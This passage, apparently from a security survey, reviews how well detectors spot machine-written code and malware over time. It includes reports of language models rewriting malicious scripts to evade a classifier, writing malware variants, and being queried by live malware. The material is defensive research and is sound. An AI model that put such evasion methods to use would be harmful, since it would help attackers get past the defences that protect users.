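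General language models had an advantage here because they did not learn from a narrow set of examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the AICD Bench test without special training, higher than any trained detector scored on the full test. That is still far too low to rely on, but stronger models have appeared since.

### Code altered to look human

DroidCollection includes machine-written code designed to pass as human-written. Orel and colleagues produced some of it by instructing models to write like a person, and the rest by training models to produce human-like code. The table compares how often detectors caught this code with how often they wrongly flagged human-written code.

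| Detector | Human-like machine code caught | Human code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 10% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 16% |
| M4, a text classifier | 73% | 60% |
| M4, retrained on DroidCollection | 67% | 9% |
| GPTSniffer, a code classifier, retrained on DroidCollection | 55% | 3% |
| DroidDetect, large version | 92% | 2% |

GPTZero flagged human-written code at almost five times the rate at which it flagged machine-written code made to look human. Its makers designed it for prose, so this result is weak evidence about how well it works on essays.

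DroidDetect, Orel and colleagues' own detector, did best because its training data included examples of the altered code. Adversarial training on domain names similarly improved detection of the generators it covered. DroidDetect was tested on the same kinds of alteration it was trained on, so whether it would catch a new kind is unknown.

In CodeMirage, the language model that wrote each machine-written file also rewrote it in a more human style without changing what the code did. This hurt most detectors' performance less than switching to code from a model they hadn't seen, since the rewritten files presumably kept many of the original model's habits. When the code was both rewritten and from an unseen model, the average F1 score was between about 0.65 and 0.70, no better than flagging every file as machine-written.

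In SemEval and AICD Bench, detectors had to sort code into four classes: human, machine-written, jointly written, and machine-written but made to look human. In SemEval, Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a macro-F1 of 0.686, compared with 0.481 for the baseline. In AICD Bench, ModernBERT correctly labelled 72% of the code made to look human. It labelled 19% as ordinary machine-written code and only 7% as human. But it also put 23% of human code in one of the other three classes, which would be too many false accusations to tolerate.

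### Files written by people and models together

Orel and colleagues write in *Droid* that purely machine-written code is rare in practice, because developers usually start with their own code and ask a model to extend or change it. They imitated this by having a model continue a file after its first 10% to 85%, fill a gap in the middle, or rewrite the whole file. When the large version of DroidDetect had to classify such files as a separate class, its average score across the three kinds of program fell from 97% to 89%.

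In AICD Bench, ModernBERT correctly identified only 39% of jointly written files. It labelled 58% as fully machine-written and just 2% as human, so it nearly always detected machine involvement but not how much the person had contributed. Many of these files were human programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten from start to finish, and whether they count as jointly written is debatable. Researchers who study text detection have the same disagreement about paraphrased essays.

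*HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) labels authorship line by line instead of giving a single verdict. This works well for a file in which a person wrote one function and a model wrote the next, but less well for a line that a model wrote and a person corrected. A line also contains even less evidence than the short snippets on which detectors already do worse.

Labels that mark code as human-written are also becoming less reliable. DroidCollection does not exclude code written after coding assistants became popular, so some of its "human" files may be partly machine-written. Orel and colleagues removed the 7% of human samples that a detector was least sure about, which slightly improved the detector's scores. But this also removes unusual human code, the kind most likely to cause false alarms. CodeMirage's 2022 cut-off gives cleaner labels, but its human examples become more dated every year.

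### What the label is worth

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Suppose 90% of a company's files are machine-written, and a detector flags 90% of those files and 10% of the human-written ones. A flag raises the probability that a file is machine-written from 90% to about 99%, so the company learns almost nothing from it. Half of the files the detector labels human-written are actually machine-written.

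The label is still useful where the rules require a person to do the work, as in a programming exam or a job interview. It could also help researchers who need human-written code, or developers who want to limit machine-written code in a new model's training data. In an exam, however, false alarms have serious consequences, and a detector would have to be trained on code by similar students solving similar problems.

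Security is a weaker reason to want code labeled as human or machine-written. Guo and colleagues cite studies in which AI-suggested code contained at least as many vulnerabilities as human code. But reviewers can look for vulnerabilities directly, whoever wrote the code, and a file that a detector labels as human may still be unsafe.

Machine authorship is even weaker evidence of malice. If 10% of harmless programs are machine-written, a perfect detector's verdict of "machine-written" can multiply the odds that a program is malicious by at most 10, which happens when every malicious program is machine-written. If 90% of harmless programs are machine-written, the maximum falls to 1.11 (1/0.9). The verdict therefore becomes weaker evidence of malice as more ordinary programmers use code-generating tools, however accurate the detector is.

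Generated domain names were better evidence of malware than machine-written code is, because little legitimate software looks up long lists of such names. Chrome, which looked up random strings, is a well-known exception. Classifiers could also mistake legitimate businesses for malware when those businesses had generated and registered names in bulk, as the advertising network Revolver Rabbit did.

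## Detecting malicious code as it changes

Machine authorship is weak evidence of malice, so security products look for malicious code more directly. They can match a file against known samples, classify it by its contents, or watch what it does when it runs.

### Matching, classifying and watching

Matching relies on signatures, which are short sequences of bytes unique to a malware sample. An analyst finds the signature, and the product blocks any file containing it. Like a blocklist of generated domains, a signature is precise but useless until somebody has found and analysed a sample.

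A static classifier examines a file's contents without running the file. EMBER, a widely used set of features, includes the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the readable text in the file, and the system functions it imports. Many static classifiers are gradient-boosted decision trees, which are series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Others are neural networks that read the raw bytes, much as the LSTM reads the characters of a domain name.

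Behavioural detection records what a program does, such as the files it creates, the other programs it starts and the settings it changes. Researchers usually run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The nearest equivalent for domain names is to judge a machine by its failed lookups instead of by the letters in each name.

Commercial products usually combine the three methods. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical sequence, in which the product first checks a file against blocklists and signatures, then applies static classifiers. If neither step settles whether the file is malicious, the product lets it run on the user's computer, where a behavioural detector is the last defence.

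### New families and deliberate disguise

Malware classifiers face the same two problems as domain-name classifiers. New families appear constantly. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) identified 6,787 families among malicious files from a 64-week period, and nearly half of those families had five files or fewer. Malware authors also disguise existing malware by encrypting or rewriting it, which changes the file's contents but not what the program does.

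*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that malware developers often submit early versions of their files to public scanning services and revise them until nothing detects them. These services combine signatures with other methods, so the developers may not know which kind of detector they have evaded.

### Tests in time order

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* how much a random split between training and test data can inflate a malware classifier's scores. They tested two well-known static classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With apps from all three years shuffled together, Drebin's F1 score was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Flagging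 every app as malicious would have scored 0.18.

As with domain names, the random split had put relatives of most test samples in the training data. An unrealistic proportion of malware can completely hide the fall in performance. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on shuffled apps and 0.96 on apps in time order, but flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

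In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps from five years, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers' performance declined less over time for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps.

EMBER2024 is a more recent dataset of over 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The files first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. (The paper reports the classifier's AUROC as both 0.9949 and 0.9969.) Joyce and colleagues point out that many uses require a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Twelve weeks is also a short time in which to measure how a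 detector ages.

*AsmRAG* (2026) covers a longer period. A classifier based on EMBER features had an F1 score of 0.948 on files from mid-2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. The score of the paper's own detector, which looks for known code with a similar function, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951.

The largest recent comparison, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), gives much worse results. It trained 30 Windows malware detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated between 2019 and 2022 from a 2022 collection. It also tested them on malware altered to be harder to detect while still working. The last column of the table shows the share of altered files each detector still caught, averaged over increasingly large alterations, with 1 as a perfect score.

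| Detector | F1, files from the training period | F1, later files | Resistance to altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, reads raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv, reads raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv, reads raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

All five perform almost equally well on files from the training period, but their performance differs enormously on later files and altered files. The hand-made features did best in both of those tests. Similarly, hand-made features helped a random forest catch some malware families whose domain names the LSTM missed.

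Some of the 30 detectors use methods designed to guarantee that small alterations cannot change the verdict, but these methods didn't solve the problem. BBDnn scored 0.79 for resistance without such a method and at most 0.62 with one, probably because many of the alterations were too large for the guarantee to cover.

The detectors' worse results on later files have more than one possible cause, because the old and new files came from different collections. The files' dates are also doubtful. Ponte and colleagues had no reliable dates of first appearance, so they used the time stamped into each program when it was built. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) found that these stamps often disagree with the date when a file first appeared, in harmless programs about as much as in malware. Some build systems, for example, deliberately replace the time with a fixed value. The results therefore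 establish that the detectors did badly on a newer collection, but not how quickly they became outdated.

### Malware that antivirus products first missed

EMBER2024 also includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that five or more unrelated products detected at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with 303,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of the test files were malware.

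The classifier's AUROC on this mixture was 0.954, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.572. This area is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens until the detector catches all the malware. It was 0.997 on the ordinary test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because malware was much rarer in the challenge test, where random guessing would have scored about 0.02.

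A better comparison is a test in which Joyce and colleagues mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. The classifier scored 0.899 even though malware made up only 0.9% of this test, so the rarity of malware cannot explain why the classifier did so much worse on the challenge set. It was better at detecting files from new families than files that had evaded antivirus products.

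The files' age doesn't explain the difference either. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, and by Raff and Kapoor's count, only 605 of the 4,868 Windows files among them are newer than the training data. Many antivirus products use machine learning, so the set probably overrepresents files that this kind of classifier tends to miss.

The problem could be worse than the challenge set suggests. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as harmless if no product detected it when they scanned it again. Any malware that every product still missed would therefore be labeled harmless, and if a classifier caught it, that would count as a false alarm.

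### Retraining

Regular retraining helps, as it did for domain names. Saul and colleagues retrained a static classifier every month with correct labels for 1% of the previous month's files. Over a year, its recall averaged 95.8%, compared with 93.6% without retraining. But someone has to supply those labels, and expert analysis is expensive.

*ADAPT* (2025) avoids some of the labelling work by training the classifier on labels it has assigned itself. This helped most on Android malware, where performance had declined most over time. It added little on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020, because the original classifiers already did well there. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) trains decision trees on data from successive two-month periods and compares their rules to look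 for signs that a malware family has changed. Defenders could use a large difference as a signal to retrain.

### Laboratory tests of malware rewritten by language models

Attackers can easily produce many versions of the same program with language models. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured how this affects a classifier. The team had a language model rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript files, most likely to be found on web pages, to fool the team's own static classifier. A separate tool checked that each script still did the same things. The classifier's verdict changed from malicious to harmless 88% of the time.

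A script rewritten to evade one detector could also evade others. In one example, 13 products on VirusTotal detected the original script and none detected the rewritten one, even four days later. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Unit 42 then made 10,000 rewritten scripts from samples from 2021 or earlier and added them to the classifier's training data. Detection of real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. This is more encouraging than the result for DeepDGA's names, which barely helped with ordinary new families. Real phishing scripts often differ from older ones only superficially, so a classifier that learns to ignore such differences should do better on them. Unit 42 doesn't report the retrained classifier's false-positive rate or whether a second round of rewriting would fool it.

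Adding rewritten samples to the training data doesn't always improve a detector. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) studied scripts that attackers plant in other people's websites. Training on versions rewritten by language models changed the detector's performance very little, because they were a small part of the data. The models also had difficulty disguising a script without changing what it did.

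Models can also write malicious programs from a description. *MalGEN* (2025) reports that on average only 4% to 7% of the engines on VirusTotal flagged such programs, though three to five engines still flagged a typical sample. The programs had never circulated, so vendors had had no chance to write signatures for them.

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much versions of a malicious program differ when a language model writes them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a data-stealing program in four parts, producing 100 versions with ordinary instructions and another 100 with instructions to vary the code. The code varied so much that methods for grouping similar programs often failed to find stable groups. But for each part, one to three simple signatures were enough to catch all 100 versions, because the model never changed how the parts connected.

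Hortea and colleagues call this variation "wide but shallow". The result is good evidence that detecting many versions need not take many signatures. However, the experimenters specified the connections themselves, so it may not hold for programs designed differently. A defender would also need to obtain a few versions before writing the signatures.

### Observed attacks

Reports of real attacks show that criminals and governments use language models to make malware, but they provide much less evidence about whether this defeats detectors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described new malware in active operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. A member of the team writes in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the Russian espionage group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL in live operations, while PROMPTFLUX, which tried to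 rewrite itself using Google's Gemini model, was experimental. Google called such malware "still nascent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives clearer evidence of disguise. It describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used against Ukrainian organisations in attacks that Google links to suspected Russian groups. Both contained large amounts of harmless code that a model had apparently written to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose, and CANFAIL contained comments marking certain blocks of code as unused.

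Google still describes much of this activity as "often experimental". The harmless code is good evidence that the malware's developers wanted to avoid detection, but not that they succeeded. Hortea and colleagues also cite the security company Bitdefender's report that another group, APT36, generates malware with AI on a large scale to reduce its costs and evade detection. None of this gives a real-world equivalent of Unit 42's 88%, which came from a test where the researchers could consult the classifier as they worked.

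### Is behaviour harder to disguise?

A common reply is that malware can change its appearance but still has to perform the same harmful actions. Ransomware has to encrypt files, and a password stealer has to send the passwords somewhere. If so, a detector that monitors behaviour should cope better with new malware families and rewritten code.

Saul and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this. They gave sandbox reports on 4,307 malware samples to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote rules describing suspicious behaviour. They discarded any rule that matched a harmless program from the same month. The remaining rules classified most new files, and the model classified the uncertain ones. They compared this system with a static classifier, training both on files from September 2019 and testing them on the next 12 months. The table gives the share of malware missed in four of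 those months.

| Month | Static, known families | Static, new families | Behaviour, known families | Behaviour, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| January 2020 | 3.8% | 34.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| May 2020 | 3.4% | 11.1% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 3.4% | 16.8% |

The behavioural system missed a smaller share of new families than the static classifier in 11 of the 12 months. Its performance on known families also declined less over time, and its miss rate there stayed between 3% and 7%. The Fynloski family first appeared four months after the training data. The static classifier labelled a Fynloski sample harmless, but the behavioural system's rules caught it because it behaved like three older families.

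Over the whole year, both systems caught an average of 93.6% of malware, because the static classifier's better results on known families in the first eight months offset the other system's advantage. The static classifier also raised fewer false alarms, at 0.10% compared with 0.24%.

Gemini 3 Pro is much newer than these files and might have learned about them in training. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the test with malware from 2026 and found a similar recall of 93.9%. This largely addresses the concern about memorisation. However, the rules in the second test also came from 2026 malware, so it doesn't measure how well rules work on later malware.

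Studies of code written or rewritten by language models also give some support to detecting malware by its behaviour. Hortea and colleagues' *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) found that model-written scripts often looked quite different from real malware but still behaved as intended, though the study did not test behavioural detection. In a separate test, Unit 42 kept only rewritten scripts whose recorded behaviour matched the original's, so a detector that used only that record would have reached the same verdict on both. But Unit 42 did not try to disguise the scripts' behaviour.

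The main weakness of the reply is that some malware detects when it is in a sandbox and stays inactive. Most of the samples that Saul and colleagues' rules missed had very short sandbox reports, either because the malware had apparently avoided detection this way or because it had crashed. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes.

Kaya and colleagues also measured detection outside the sandbox, using records of about 26,000 programs running on real computers, including malware that had got past a commercial product's earlier defences. All the figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%.

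| Behavioural detector trained on | Tested on | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Sandboxes | about 95% |
| Sandboxes | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

Part of the fall came from the choice of malware. A behavioural detector in a real product sees only the files that signatures and static classifiers couldn't identify as safe or malicious, and these are harder than average. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted for this, recall in the sandbox fell from 95% to about 60%. The rest of the fall, from 60% to 17%, came with the move to real computers, where the same program can behave very differently from one machine to the next. The detectors had also learned to treat short records as suspicious, because malware that shuts down in a sandbox leaves a short record, but that rule doesn't work on real computers. The best corrections the researchers tried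 raised recall only to 22% and 52%.

Saul and colleagues tested in sandboxes and on a standard malware collection, conditions in which earlier behavioural detectors also did very well. The advantage they report on new malware families may not hold on users' computers.

Harmless programs also do many of the things that malware does. When Gemini classified sandbox reports without the rules, it caught 96% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. For example, it treated changes to a computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious, but a rule based on such changes matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs. Malware can change its behaviour only so far and still do its work, but much of that work may look ordinary.

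Combining the methods makes up for some of their weaknesses. Trident, the full system of Saul and colleagues, takes a majority vote among the static classifier, the behavioural rules and Gemini's own classification. It caught 96.4% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.03%, better than any of its parts. An attacker would have to disguise both the file and its behaviour to evade it, although detecting a program that stays inactive in the sandbox would still depend mostly on the static classifier.

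Malware that queries a language model while it runs could weaken the reply further, because it can vary its actions as well as its code. But defenders can look for the queries themselves. PROMPTSPY, an Android program described in Google's 2026 report, sent descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini to determine where to tap. Google responded by disabling the accounts and other resources behind it.
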